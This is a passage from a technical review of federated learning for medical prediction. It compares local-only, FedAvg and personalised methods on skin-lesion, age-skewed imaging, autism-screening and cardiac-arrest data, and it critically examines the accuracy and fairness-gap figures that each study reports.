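In Chang and Shokri's appendix, the precision-recall curves did differ, especially at the most biased site. Precision is the share of flagged people who really have the outcome, and it was higher for men. Chang and Shokri attribute this to the imbalance in the data and call ROC curves misleading in such cases. That is only partly fair, since precision also depends on how common the outcome is. With the 77% and 23% from the example, precision is 69% in a group where 40% have the disease and 46% in a group where 20% have it, although the model's error rates are the same in both. A gap in precision matters to the patients whom a model flags wrongly, but it doesn't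 prove that the model treats the groups differently.

Medical models with nearly the same overall AUC can also have different gaps between groups. At one simulated site in *FairFML* (2024), a study of cardiac arrest, FedAvg had an overall AUC of 91.7 and a gap between men and women of 13.9 points at the cut-off, while a personalised variant had an AUC of 91.6 and a gap of 5.5 points. FairLoRA's glaucoma results showed the same pattern.

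*FedDAG* (2025) includes a test on the skin benchmark in which FedAvg trained a model on five of the six sites and tested it on the sixth. When the New York site was held out, the AUC was 73.6 but the accuracy was only 27.8%, so the model ranked patients tolerably but misdiagnosed most of them. When one of the Vienna machines was held out, accuracy was 72.5%, although its share of ordinary moles is about the same as New York's. This is probably because the training data included images from the Vienna clinic's other two machines.

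A study that reports only AUC gaps should also report each group's true and false positive rates at the cut-off the hospital would use. This applies to much of the chest X-ray evidence, including the rewards that Pandl and colleagues calculated from differences in AUC. In the skin experiment, Chang and Shokri instead measured accuracy, which depends on the model's decisions, and the harm they found might be smaller if measured by AUC.

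### Have later methods removed the loss?

Several groups have since trained on all six sites of the skin benchmark with more rounds and better starting networks. Most report balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnosis equal weight however rare it is. Centre 2 has six diagnoses, and a model that labelled every image there a mole would have 94% accuracy but 17% balanced accuracy.

The table compares local-only training, a plain shared model and a personalised method in two of these studies. Leclercq and colleagues trained for up to 1,500 rounds and tested each site's model after its last local training. Tupper and Gagné froze a network pretrained on everyday pictures and trained only small LoRA adapters. Their plain method, FedIT, averages the whole adapter, and their personalised method, FedSA, shares only part of it.

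| Centre (images) | Leclercq: local-only | Leclercq: FedAvg | Leclercq: PAFP-alt | Tupper: local-only | Tupper: FedIT | Tupper: FedSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (12,400) | 80.2 | 80.0 | 76.5 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 75.3 |
| 2 (4,000) | 75.5 | 55.9 | 71.9 | 85.0 | 77.5 | 87.2 |
| 3 (3,400) | 70.7 | 67.1 | 64.4 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 75.3 |
| 4 (2,300) | 70.2 | 57.5 | 66.2 | 61.4 | 51.4 | 64.7 |
| 5 (800) | 64.2 | 23.6 | 63.6 | 65.3 | 47.4 | 66.5 |
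| 6 (440) | 35.7 | 55.6 | 62.6 | 35.6 | 68.5 | 73.2 |
| Mean | 66.1 | 56.6 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 73.7 |

Longer training did not fix the plain shared model, FedAvg. Leclercq and colleagues found that local-only training beats FedAvg at five of the six centres, and that FedAvg scores 41 points lower at centre 5, the New York site. In Tupper and Gagné's results, the two methods have the same mean, but only because FedAvg's gain of 33 points at centre 6 offsets its losses of 8 to 18 points at centres 2, 4 and 5.

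Studies that used ordinary accuracy found smaller losses. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning*, measured 65.4% for local-only training and 64.7% for FedAvg after 1,000 rounds. *PLayer-FL* (2025) reports 68.9% for local-only training, the best of all the methods compared, and 66.4% for FedAvg. In *Federated CLIP for Resource-Efficient Heterogeneous Medical Image Classification* (2025), FedAvg reached 72.1% when it started from CLIP. With careful training, the 11-point average loss that Chang and Shokri measured shrinks to between 1 and 3 points of accuracy, but the plain shared model still doesn't beat local-only training.

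Personalised methods recover most of the performance that FedAvg loses. PAFP, from Leclercq and colleagues, gives each site small private modules within the network. These modules shift the network's internal signals towards a common average so that the shared layers receive similar input from every site, much as FedBN does for differences between scanners. The "alt" version, which trains the private modules and the shared layers in separate rounds, reduces the gap between the best and worst centres from 56 points under FedAvg to 14. The same study found that letting each site rescale the model's final scores to match its own mix of diagnoses did not help.

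It is unclear whether these methods are better than staying out of the federation. PAFP-alt has a higher mean than local-only training, but only because of centre 6; it is lower at the other five. Weighted by the number of images, local-only training reaches 75.6% and the best PAFP variant 73.0%. This is easy to overlook because Leclercq and colleagues treat local-only training as a reference and highlight only the best federated results. FedSA does better and beats local-only training at centres 2 to 6, but its lead at centres 2 to 5 is 1 to 3 points, and some results vary by 9 points between runs.

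The gain at centre 6 is large in both studies, and the site is the kind of small hospital that should benefit from joining. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because the site has only about 88 test images and four of its six diagnoses each make up less than 2% of its images. Each of these four diagnoses probably has one or two test images but counts for a sixth of the balanced accuracy, so a single lesion can move the result by 8 to 17 points.

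The methods also don't perform consistently across studies. Ditto trains a personal model at each site and penalises it for moving too far from the shared one. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, it beat local-only training by 4 points of accuracy and raised accuracy at the worst centre from 41.1% to 52.2%. In Leclercq and colleagues' comparison, it fell 11 points of balanced accuracy below local-only training. The two studies used different networks and measures, and a hospital could not have predicted either result from the other.

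Chang and Shokri's finding that pooled training did no damage also holds up less well on balanced accuracy. Tupper and Gagné's pooled model has a balanced accuracy of 66.5% at centre 2, against 85.0% for the centre's own model. Chang and Shokri measured the corresponding plain accuracies as 97.3% and 97.2%. The pooled model can be just as good at recognising moles and much worse at recognising the few other lesions photographed there, which are the ones a doctor most needs to find.

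All these later results are by centre and not by sex, so they leave the other half of the skin finding untested. The closest follow-up uses census data. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Friends in Unexpected Places*, found that personalised training alone can narrow the gaps between groups at individual sites, even when the method takes no account of fairness. They also propose a method that keeps several shared models and lets each site choose the one with the lowest value of

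$$\gamma \cdot \text{loss} + (1-\gamma) \cdot \text{fairness gap},$$

both measured on the site's own records. With $\gamma = 1$ a site looks only at its loss, and with $\gamma = 0$ only at its gap. On the income task with 51 sites, where they exaggerated the differences between some states, choosing by the gap alone made the model about as fair as methods designed for that purpose.

A hospital federation can't assume that this would work on skin images. With $\gamma = 1$, the method is identical to an older one, IFCA, which had the lowest average accuracy (53.6%) of all the methods Guo and colleagues compared on the six skin sites. At the worst centre, IFCA classified 23% of the images correctly.

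## Simulated hospitals with different age mixes

The skin studies tested each model on images from the centres that had trained it. This measures performance on a hospital's current patients, but not how well the model would perform if those patients changed. *FedMedICL* (2024), the benchmark behind the earlier finding about contrast in retinal photographs, measures both. Alhamoud and colleagues split six public image collections into simulated hospitals, mostly by patient age, then tested the same models on local test sets and on a shared test set with the patient mix of the whole collection.

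### How the sites differ

| Collection | Images | Diagnoses | Sites differ in | Imbalance factor | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | chest X-rays | 2 | age | 9.6 | 50 |
| CheXCOVID | CheXpert plus COVID-19 X-rays | 3 | age | 10.8 | 10 |
| HAM10000 | magnified skin lesions | 7 | age | 58.3 | 10 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | photographs of skin conditions | 3 | skin type | 5.4 | 10 |
| OL3I | CT slices | 2 | age | 22.1 | 10 |
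| PAPILA | retinal photographs | 3 | age | 5.2 | 10 |

The imbalance factor is the number of images with the most common diagnosis divided by the number with the rarest. Alhamoud and colleagues give skin type as the grouping for PAPILA in their main text, but this must be a mistake, because their appendix lists age.

Each federation contains balanced and skewed sites. Let $p_i^k$ be the share of site $k$'s patients who belong to group $i$, out of $m$ groups. At a *balanced* site every share is close to $1/m$, while at a *skewed* site at least one share is far larger ($p_i^k \gg 1/m$). With four age brackets, a balanced site has about 25% of its patients in each, while a skewed site might have 70% in one. The paper doesn't give the proportion of each kind of site or the strength of the skew.

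A balanced site has about the same number of patients in each age bracket, so its age mix can differ from the full collection's. For example, if people under 40 are one of four brackets and make up 10% of the collection, they make up about 25% of the patients at a balanced site but still 10% of the shared test set. Both kinds of site therefore train on a different age mix from the one in the shared test set.

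Each site's images also fall into four consecutive periods with different age mixes, and the mix changes independently at each site. Alhamoud and colleagues chose four periods to imitate the seasons, because events such as flu waves change who comes to hospital. A site trains on one period's images and then moves on to the next. In each round, each site takes five training steps of ten images each, and then the server averages the models. With so few steps, client drift within a round should be small.

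The number of sites is meant to keep sites similar in size across collections, but PAPILA is far too small for that. It has 488 photographs of 244 people, so splitting them across ten sites and four periods leaves about 12 photographs per site and period, including those for testing. CheXpert has over 220,000 images, so 50 sites and four periods leave about 1,100 images per site and period.

After each period, Alhamoud and colleagues test every site's model on that site's local test sets for all periods so far. After the fourth, they also test the final models on the shared set. Their measure is LTR accuracy, named after *long-tailed recognition*, the study of data with a few common categories and many rare ones:

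$$\text{LTR} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i=j]$$

Here $L$ is the number of diagnoses, $N_j$ is the number of test images whose true diagnosis $y_i$ is $j$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's diagnosis. The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise. This metric is the same as the balanced accuracy used in the skin studies.

### Class balancing and group balancing

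The benchmark compares local-only training with plain FedAvg and with six techniques added to FedAvg:

- *Class balancing* fills each training batch with equal numbers of images from every diagnosis.
- *Group balancing* does the same for demographic groups.
- *CRT* trains the network normally and then retrains its last layer on class-balanced data.
- *Experience replay* keeps some images from earlier periods and mixes them into later training.
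- *MixUp* blends pairs of images and their labels.
- *SWAD* averages the weights from many successive training steps.

Class balancing beat every other method on five of the six collections, and group balancing was best on PAPILA. CRT and SWAD performed poorly on every collection, although both had done well in earlier benchmarks that tested one kind of difference at a time. Alhamoud and colleagues attribute this to the short rounds, because SWAD needs many steps to converge and CRT's two stages are cumbersome when sites must exchange models often and adapt quickly.

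The five wins are weaker evidence than they seem. On OL3I, class balancing and the other methods all scored around 50%, the result of always predicting the majority class, so class balancing's lead there is meaningless. CheXCOVID consists largely of CheXpert images, so the wins on those two datasets are not independent. The paper presents the LTR results only as graphs, which one of its reviewers objected to, and the text doesn't state how large the leads are.

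The experiment also does not show whether joining the federation helped. The winning method both shares a model across sites and balances its batches by class, while the local-only models do neither. The benchmark has no class-balanced local-only model, which would have separated the two effects. The text also does not compare local-only training with plain FedAvg. It is not obvious which would do better, since Leclercq and colleagues found that local-only training beat FedAvg on this same measure at five of six skin centres.

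### Why class balancing suits this measure

LTR accuracy gives every diagnosis equal weight. Class balancing does the same during training, so it trains the model for the measure used to evaluate it. Suppose a collection has nine healthy patients for every sick one, and a model trained on ordinary batches gives a patient a 30% risk. That is three times the average risk, but the model still predicts "healthy" because that diagnosis is more likely. In balanced batches, sick patients are nine times as common relative to healthy ones, so the odds for the same patient rise from 0.43 to 3.9, a risk of 79%, and the model predicts "sick".

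A hospital could get much of this benefit without new training by lowering the FedAvg model's cut-off from 50% to 10%, an option the benchmark does not include. In their published reply to reviewers, Alhamoud and colleagues report that FedAvg has an AUC of 66.9 on OL3I and 73.4 on PAPILA. So on OL3I the model ranks patients better than chance, even though its diagnoses are no better than always predicting the majority class.

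The cut-off cannot be the whole problem on OL3I, because class balancing failed there too. Only about 4% of the images show the rarer outcome, so roughly two in three ordinary batches of ten contain none. Balancing puts five in every batch by repeating the few such images a site has, and the network may memorise them.

In a separate experiment, Alhamoud and colleagues simulated COVID-19 reaching five hospitals over four periods. At three of them, the share of patients with COVID-19 rose from 0% to 10%, 50% and 90%. At the other two, it stayed at 0% for two periods and then rose to 10% and 50%. Models trained with class and group balancing quickly learned to recognise COVID-19 but became worse at recognising the old diseases. Those trained with experience replay kept their performance on the old diseases but were slow to learn the new one. Those trained only on local data forgot much of what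 they had learned about the old diseases and were also slow to learn the new one. This last result is the clearest evidence in the benchmark for joining a federation, but it concerns a sudden change in disease, not differences in age.

### Agreement between local and shared tests

The methods that did best on the local test sets also tended to do best on the shared set. Alhamoud and colleagues take this as a sign that better performance on local patients goes with better performance on a different demographic mix.

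The averaging alone would produce much of this agreement. The score for each method is a mean over all sites, and after the fourth period a local score for ten sites combines 40 test results. In the earlier example of a model that is less accurate for older patients, the two hospitals had accuracies of 88% and 82%, with a mean of 85%. A shared test set with equal numbers from both age groups also gives 85%, so neither figure shows the six-point gap between the hospitals.

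The benchmark creates hospitals with different age mixes but does not publish how much accuracy differs between them. A method could raise mean accuracy by improving results at balanced hospitals while worsening them at hospitals with mostly older patients, and the published results would not show this. The benchmark also does not report accuracy by age group, so any gap between groups would be hidden too. The ranking of methods can help a federation choose one for the average hospital, but a hospital with an unusual patient mix can learn little from it about how accurate the model would be for its own patients.

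Age skew also always coincides with change over time. If a site's accuracy falls in the third period, its new patients may be harder to diagnose, or the model may have forgotten what it learned from earlier ones. The first problem calls for a remedy such as more data from the affected age group, and the second for one such as experience replay. A run with the same skewed sites, but with age mixes that stay constant over time, would show which cause is responsible. Alhamoud and colleagues have published their code, including scripts for the FedAvg runs on each dataset, so other researchers could add such a run and report results for each site separately.

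Reviewers also objected that all the hospitals were simulated and differed almost only in age. Alhamoud and colleagues replied that public collections from several real centres usually have two to five sites, while a national network such as the United Kingdom's would have more than 2,000. Simulation allows larger federations but leaves out the scanner differences that mattered in the chest and brain images. Since then, including change over time has not become standard in such tests. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) notes that most federated work on medical images still assumes fixed data, and that few experiments with changing data use CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR.

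### Why PAPILA is different

To explain why group balancing won on PAPILA, Alhamoud and colleagues measured image contrast, the variation in grey level between neighbouring pixels. They compared patients aged 60 or over with younger ones using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{60 and over}} - \bar{x}_{\text{under 60}}}{s}$$

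The size of the standardized difference in contrast between age groups, $d$, was 0.01 for CheXpert, 0.14 for HAM10000 and 0.40 for PAPILA. If contrast is normally distributed, these values correspond to AUCs of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.61 for guessing a patient's age group from contrast alone. So contrast doesn't help predict age group from a chest X-ray, and it helps a little with a retinal photograph. The difference in PAPILA is unlikely to be chance, because with 244 people, about half of them 60 or over, the standard error of $d$ is at most about 0.13.

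They hypothesize that differences between age groups matter more in PAPILA than differences in how common the diagnoses are, and that the reverse holds elsewhere. PAPILA has the lowest imbalance factor (5.2), so class balancing has the least to correct there. But this is not enough to explain the result, because class balancing performed best on Fitzpatrick17k, whose factor is almost the same (5.4). Contrast is a more plausible cause. It fits known age-related changes in the eye and the large accuracy gap between age groups that MEDFAIR, an earlier fairness benchmark, found on PAPILA. However, contrast is only one image property, and it was measured on only three of the six collections.

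Group balancing may also have scored highest by chance. If a fifth of PAPILA's photographs are used for testing, the rarest diagnosis has about 15 test images, and classifying one more of them correctly raises the LTR accuracy by about 2 points.

### One age group per site

*Federated learning for fair autism spectrum disorder screening across age-heterogeneous populations* (Rekik, Mehmood and Berriche, 2026) treats three public questionnaire datasets as separate sites, one with 292 children, one with 104 adolescents and one with 704 adults. Each site has only one age group, so any accuracy gap between sites is also a gap between age groups. The share of people labelled as autistic also differs, at 48% of the children, 61% of the adolescents and 27% of the adults.

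The table gives the accuracy at each site in per cent. In FedPer, a personalised method, sites share most of the network but keep their own final layers. q-FedAvg gives extra weight to sites where the model has a high loss.

| Method | Children | Adolescents | Adults | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, not federated | 96.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 15.1 |
| FedAvg | 96.0 | 87.2 | 82.5 | 13.5 |
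| FedPer | 97.2 | 89.5 | 86.3 | 10.9 |
| q-FedAvg | 96.2 | 89.0 | 86.8 | 9.4 |

Adults have the lowest accuracy under FedAvg even though they make up 64% of the people and so have 64% of the weight in the average. A small weight therefore cannot explain their low accuracy. FedPer and q-FedAvg both narrow the gap by raising the adults' accuracy without lowering the children's. The gains for adolescents amount to about two more people out of 104 predicted correctly.

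Rekik and colleagues also report a global accuracy for each method, 88.57% for FedAvg. They describe it as the result on a pooled test set, but FedAvg's figure is the unweighted mean of 96.0, 87.2 and 82.5. Weighting by the number of people would give 86.5%, because the adults would count for more.

The paper's evidence on generalisation comes from training on one age group and testing on another. A centralised model trained on adults lost 14.2% in accuracy when tested on children, while the federated model lost 7.6%. From children to adults, the losses were 9.8% and 4.3%. The "centralised" model saw only one age group, so it was a local-only model tested on another site's patients, and these results do not compare pooled with federated training. The federated model normally trains at all three sites, and the paper does not explain how it calculated a loss for that model. If the children's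 site took part, the federated model had already learned from children, and a pooled model would have had the same advantage.

Other figures conflict with each other. The study reports a sensitivity of 81.3% for FedAvg on children. Since 48% of the children have the autism label, missing 18.7% of those with the label would limit accuracy to at most 91%, but the reported accuracy is 96.0%. The error counts for the random forest include 97 children, 33 adolescents and 239 adults with the label, but the datasets contain 139, 63 and 189. The table of accuracies is therefore weak evidence for small differences between methods.

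### Labels made from the model's own inputs

The larger problem is that the models predict a questionnaire result rather than a doctor's diagnosis. The datasets come from the AQ-10, a screening questionnaire in which each of ten answers scores 0 or 1, and the label records whether the total reaches a cut-off. *Autism Screening Adult* (Thabtah, 2017) and *Autistic Spectrum Disorder Screening Data for Children* (Thabtah) both list the ten answers that determine the label among the input features. OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning data, describes a further column in the adult dataset that holds the total, computed automatically.

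A model with all ten answers can therefore reproduce the label by adding them up. This probably explains why ten of the 17 model configurations that *ASD-Bench* (2026) compared on 4,068 AQ-10 records reached a perfect AUC and F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) for adults. No question stood out as important for adults. *ASD-Bench* links this to adults masking their social difficulties, but a label that counts ten answers equally would produce the same pattern. The best F1 for adolescents was only 0.837, so the simple rule may not account for every age group in that collection.

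The federated study's 81% to 87% for adults is low compared with perfect scores. Rekik and colleagues discarded about 35% of the input features before training, and if these included some of the ten answers, the model could not compute the total. They also list "screening result" among the features they compared across age groups. If that column contains the total and a model had received it, a single cut-off would have classified everyone correctly.

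The scoring rule is the same at every age, although the questions vary. A model that had learned the rule from adults would label children correctly, so the 14.2% loss cannot come from autism taking a different form in childhood. The model either learned the rule imperfectly or relied on other inputs that differ between the datasets. One such input is the respondent's relationship to the person screened, because parents often answer for children. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between this input's distributions in the child and adult data is 0.78, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A study of how well autism screening carries over between age groups would need labels from clinical assessments made independently of the questionnaire.

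## Cardiac arrest outcomes with sites split by race or age

*FairFML*, the cardiac arrest study mentioned earlier, predicts a clinical outcome, whereas the autism study predicted a questionnaire score. Its simulated sites have patients who overlap in age and race. A team led from Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore posted it in 2024 and later published a two-page version in the proceedings of the MEDINFO 2025 congress. According to the 2026 review *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, few studies in the field formally check fairness or stability across sites.

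The records cover 7,425 adults in North America whose hearts stopped outside hospital between 2011 and 2015 and started beating again before they reached it. The model predicts whether a patient will leave hospital with little or no disability, as 793 (10.7%) did. It is a logistic regression on seven inputs: age, cause of the arrest, whether anyone saw it, whether the heart's first recorded rhythm would respond to a shock, whether a bystander gave CPR, the ambulance's response time, and whether the patient received adrenaline. Sex and race are not inputs. The fairness gap is the equalised odds difference between men and women.

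### Four ways to split the records

| Split | What differs between sites | Patients per site | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four sites | 83% to 50% White | 1,484 to 2,477 | 10.1% to 11.3% |
| Age, four sites | mean age 70 to 60 | 1,314 to 2,759 | 7.5% to 12.5% |
| Race, six sites | 89% to 48% White | 1,113 to 1,436 | 9.3% to 11.8% |
| Age, six sites | mean age 71 to 59 | 1,074 to 1,477 | 7.9% to 12.6% |

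*FairFML* reports in its main text that mean age ranges from about 60 to 80 across sites, but no site in its table of site characteristics has a mean above 71. Ages within a site have a standard deviation of 13 to 17 years, so even the oldest and youngest sites have many patients of similar ages. Splitting by age changes sites' outcome rates more than splitting by race does, because older patients recover less often.

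Men make up 57% to 62% of patients at every site in all four splits. The sites therefore differ in age or race but hardly at all in sex. If the fairness gap between men and women varies from site to site, the sites' shares of men and women can't be the reason.

### A penalty inside each site's training

Each site adds two terms to its usual loss $L$ and minimises

$$L(w) + \lambda f(w) + \gamma \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad f(w) = \frac{1}{n_1 n_2} \sum_{i \in S_1,\, j \in S_2} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_j]\,(w \cdot x_i - w \cdot x_j).$$

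Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the site's male and female patients, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their numbers, $y$ is the outcome, and $w \cdot x$ is the score that the logistic regression turns into a probability. The penalty $f$ is the average difference in score over all pairs of one man and one woman with the same outcome. The last term keeps the weights small.

The score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the penalty acts on inputs that differ between the sexes. Suppose that, among patients with a poor outcome, 30% of men and 20% of women had a shockable rhythm, and that this input has a weight of 2. The input then raises the men's average score by 0.2 more than the women's. Training can shrink this difference by lowering the weight, but the model then makes less use of a good predictor.

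The penalty comes mostly from patients with poor outcomes. If 10.7% of each sex recover well, both patients recover well in 1.1% of pairs and both do badly in 79.7%, about 70 times as many. The penalty therefore acts mainly on false positives and only indirectly on patients who recover, although the equalised odds difference counts errors in both outcome groups.

The printed formula can also go below zero, so training could keep lowering men's scores after the gap had closed. The formula was probably meant to square the average, which would prevent this.

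The Duke-NUS team chose the penalty's strength $\lambda$ from the data. Each site trains alone with a rising $\lambda$ until its accuracy drops below 99.5% of its accuracy without the penalty. According to the main text, the largest value that any site reaches sets the range for federated training, but a caption in the supplement gives the smallest. The largest value may reduce accuracy too much at other sites. The user then tries equally spaced values within the range and searches for a good $\gamma$ for each. The final values of $\lambda$ were between 1 and 3. Accuracy is a weak check here, since a model that predicted a poor outcome for every patient would be right 89% of the time.

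### Joining without the penalty

*FairFML* includes pooled, local-only and FedAvg models without the penalty, and also Per-FedAvg, a personalised method. Per-FedAvg looks for shared weights that work well after each site has adjusted them with a little training of its own:

$$\min_w \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} F_k\big(w - \alpha \nabla F_k(w)\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the shared model after one training step of size $\alpha$ on site $k$'s patients, and $F_k$ is the model's loss on those patients. The penalty can be added to either federated method.

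The table gives results at three sites of the six-site age split, with AUC and the equalised odds difference multiplied by 100.

| Training | Site 1 (mean age 71): AUC | Gap | Site 2 (68): AUC | Gap | Site 6 (59): AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 91.8 | 13.0 | 89.7 | 26.2 | 85.9 | 9.8 |
| Local-only | 91.9 | 17.4 | 88.5 | 16.2 | 85.6 | 7.8 |
| FedAvg | 91.7 | 13.9 | 89.7 | 20.0 | 85.9 | 10.6 |
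| Per-FedAvg | 91.6 | 5.5 | 89.1 | 10.0 | 85.5 | 6.2 |
| FedAvg with penalty | 90.8 | 5.9 | 88.0 | 4.4 | 85.0 | 5.2 |
| Per-FedAvg with penalty | 90.6 | 4.8 | 87.8 | 4.7 | 84.5 | 4.2 |

At site 2, joining the federation through FedAvg raised the AUC by 1.2 points and widened the gap between men and women by 3.8 points. The AUC and the gap also increased at sites 5 and 6, but by less. The AUC fell slightly at sites 1, 3 and 4, while the gap narrowed at sites 1 and 4 and did not change at site 3.

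Across the four splits, FedAvg raised the AUC at 10 of the 20 sites but widened the gap at seven of those 10. Across all 20, the gap widened at 11 sites, narrowed at six and stayed the same at three. The four splits rearrange the same patients, so the 20 results are not independent. The average gap barely changed in three of the splits and fell from 13.5 to 11.9 points in the four-site race split.

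The gap at site 2 probably widened under FedAvg because of one man. The supplement doesn't list the number of patients behind each gap, but site 2 should have about 36 test patients with a good outcome, and the printed figures fit 26 men and 10 women exactly. On those counts, the local-only model recognised 25 men and eight women, a gap of 16.2 points. FedAvg recognised all 26 men and eight women, which makes the gap 20 points. The pooled model recognised 25 men and seven women, one woman fewer than the local-only model, which adds 10 points to the gap. With so few patients, the standard error of the gap is about 13 points.

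Joining the federation also did little to improve accuracy. A logistic regression with seven inputs has only eight parameters, and a site with 750 training patients can estimate them reasonably well alone. FedAvg's average AUC ranged from 0.4 points below the local-only average to 0.6 points above it, depending on the split. In the six-site race split, FedAvg's AUC was lower than the local-only AUC at every site.

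Per-FedAvg did not change these results much. Its average AUC was 0.1 to 0.6 points below FedAvg's in every split. Its average gap was larger than FedAvg's in both four-site splits and smaller in both six-site splits.

### What the 65% stands for

The *FairFML* abstract reports that the method improves fairness by up to 65% compared with the pooled model, and the main text reports a maximum AUC loss below 0.02. The 65% comes from one combination, Per-FedAvg with the penalty in the four-site race split, where the average gap fell to 4.4 points from 12.3 with pooled training. The other seven combinations of split and method reduced the gap by 44% to 62%. The demographic parity difference, which compares how often the model predicts a good outcome for men and for women, fell by 28% to 49%.

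The average AUC over sites fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points, which is within the limit on the AUC loss, but three individual sites lost more than 2 points. The trade looks worse when a hospital compares the result with its own model, because FedAvg with the penalty had a lower AUC than local-only training at 17 of the 20 sites. The local-only models had no penalty, so the study doesn't rule out the simpler choice of staying out of the federation and adding the same penalty to local training.

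The gap can close because the model recognises more of the women who will recover, or fewer of the men. *FairFML* doesn't report each sex's rates, but some can be worked out. If the shares of men and women with a predicted good outcome differ by $D$ and the smaller divided by the larger is $R$, the larger share is $D/(1-R)$. At site 6 of the six-site age split, FedAvg predicted a good outcome for 43% of one sex, presumably men, and 29% of the other. With the penalty, the shares were 22% and 16%. The difference fell by about half, but the smaller share was still about 70% of the larger. If these figures are right, most of the improvement came from predicting recovery less often for both sexes, and the model must have missed more men and women who went on to recover. Those patients would be harmed if doctors used the prediction when deciding how long to continue intensive treatment.

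Some of the figures can't be right, however. For FedAvg with the penalty at site 2, *FairFML* lists a gap of 4.4 points and an equalised odds ratio of 0.90. The equalised odds ratio is the smaller of two ratios between the sexes, one for true positive rates and one for false positive rates.

- The true positive rates can't produce a gap of 4.4. With 26 men and 10 women they differ by multiples of 1/130, and the nearest possible gaps are 3.8 and 4.6.
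- The false positive rates can't produce it either. With a ratio of 0.90 or more, a gap of 4.4 would need a false positive rate of at least 44% in one sex, but the model predicts a good outcome for at most 35% of either.

A ratio of exactly 0.90 does fit a model that recognises nine of the 10 women and all 26 men. The gap would then be 10 points, the same as for Per-FedAvg without a penalty. The second site of the four-site age split has a similar mismatch.

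The averages are also suspiciously small. In the six-site splits, a test set has about 40 patients who recovered, perhaps 27 men and 13 women. If a model recognised 85% of each group, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 10 points. The penalised models average 5 to 7 points, less than expected even from a perfectly fair model. One possible explanation is how the team chose $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. It divided the records 70:30 into training and test sets and mentions no validation set. If it chose these settings by their results on the test patients, it would have picked ones that happened to make the gap small on those patients.

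The penalty probably makes the model rely less on inputs that separate men from women, since its formula rewards that. The size of the benefit is much less certain than the 65% figure implies, and a hospital can't tell from these results whether its female patients would be better off.

### Several characteristics at once

The supplement to *FairFML* also breaks down the gap between men and women by race. The gap is 8 points among White patients, 16 among Black patients, 25 among Hispanic patients and 39 among Asian patients. The last figure is based on very few people, since only 421 patients are Asian and 44 of them recovered well. The breakdown is still a fair argument against treating sex on its own, because a model can have a small average gap between men and women but a large one within a minority.

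*Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called FedIDA. The team included several members of the *FairFML* team and used the same 7,425 records, now divided among four sites by age and race together. FedIDA forms eight groups from four racial or ethnic categories and two sexes, and extends the penalty to all pairs of groups. The printed formula has the same flaw as *FairFML*'s, but here the total is zero for any model, because the formula sums over every ordered pair of groups and so counts each pair of patients once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

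FedIDA also rebalances the training data. Within each batch, a site sorts patients into 16 combinations of group and outcome and draws a fixed number from each. If a combination has too few patients, the site creates artificial ones by copying real patients and adding random noise to their inputs.

| Logistic regression, average over four sites | AUC | Gap in predicted good outcomes | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in precision |
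|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 88.2 | 17.7 | 18.4 | 42.3 |
| Local-only | 87.7 | 17.9 | 18.7 | 44.6 |
| FedAvg | 88.5 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 34.8 |
| FedAvg with FedIDA | 85.6 | 13.3 | 13.6 | 28.0 |

Each gap is the difference between the best and worst of the eight groups. FedIDA reduces it by about a quarter on the first two measures and a fifth on the third, but lowers AUC by 2.9 points. A small neural network gave similar results. Under FedAvg, the gap in predicted good outcomes has a standard deviation of 12 points across the four sites, so a 4-point average improvement is hard to tell from chance. Wu and colleagues used a separate validation set but don't report the gap in true positive rates, so it is unknown whether the method recognises more of the minority patients who recover.

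Rebalancing alone cut the gap in false positive rates from 18.0 to 14.8 points and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. The penalty alone, at a strength of 2, cut the gap only to 16.5 points and lowered AUC by 2.7 points. Most of the reduction in this gap therefore came from rebalancing. A stronger penalty did more than rebalancing, however, to reduce the gap in the share of predicted good outcomes.

Rebalancing can't create information about patients a site has never seen. At one of the four sites, Hispanic women are 0.9% of the patients and none of them recovered well, so there are no good outcomes to copy. Asian women at the same site are 0.8%, and their recovery rate of 5.9% fits one woman out of 17. Every artificial Asian woman with a good outcome would be a copy of that one patient with noise added, provided she is in the training data. FedAvg can still pass on what other sites learned about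 such patients, but the local step adds nothing.

Wu and colleagues support the method with a theorem that rebalancing improves fairness with high probability. The theorem compares a fixed model's gap on the original data with its gap on the rebalanced data. It doesn't cover the effect of training on rebalanced data, as FedIDA does, or the gap among real patients, whose demographics aren't rebalanced.

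### Correcting the shared model at each site

Adding a fairness penalty during training requires the sites to agree on which groups to protect and how strongly. In *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework* (Zhou and Goel, 2025), the sites instead train an ordinary FedAvg model, and then each site corrects its own copy for fairness using data from its own training patients. Each site can choose its own fairness measure or skip the correction, and it sends no group information to the server.

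One version of the correction changes only the model's outputs. For each group $a$ and each prediction $\hat{y}$ (1 if the model flags the patient and 0 if not), the site calculates a probability

$$p_{\hat{y}a} = \Pr(\tilde{Y} = 1 \mid \hat{Y} = \hat{y},\, A = a)$$

of flagging the patient in the end. With two groups there are four such numbers, and a linear program finds the set that makes the fewest errors while giving both groups equal true and false positive rates.

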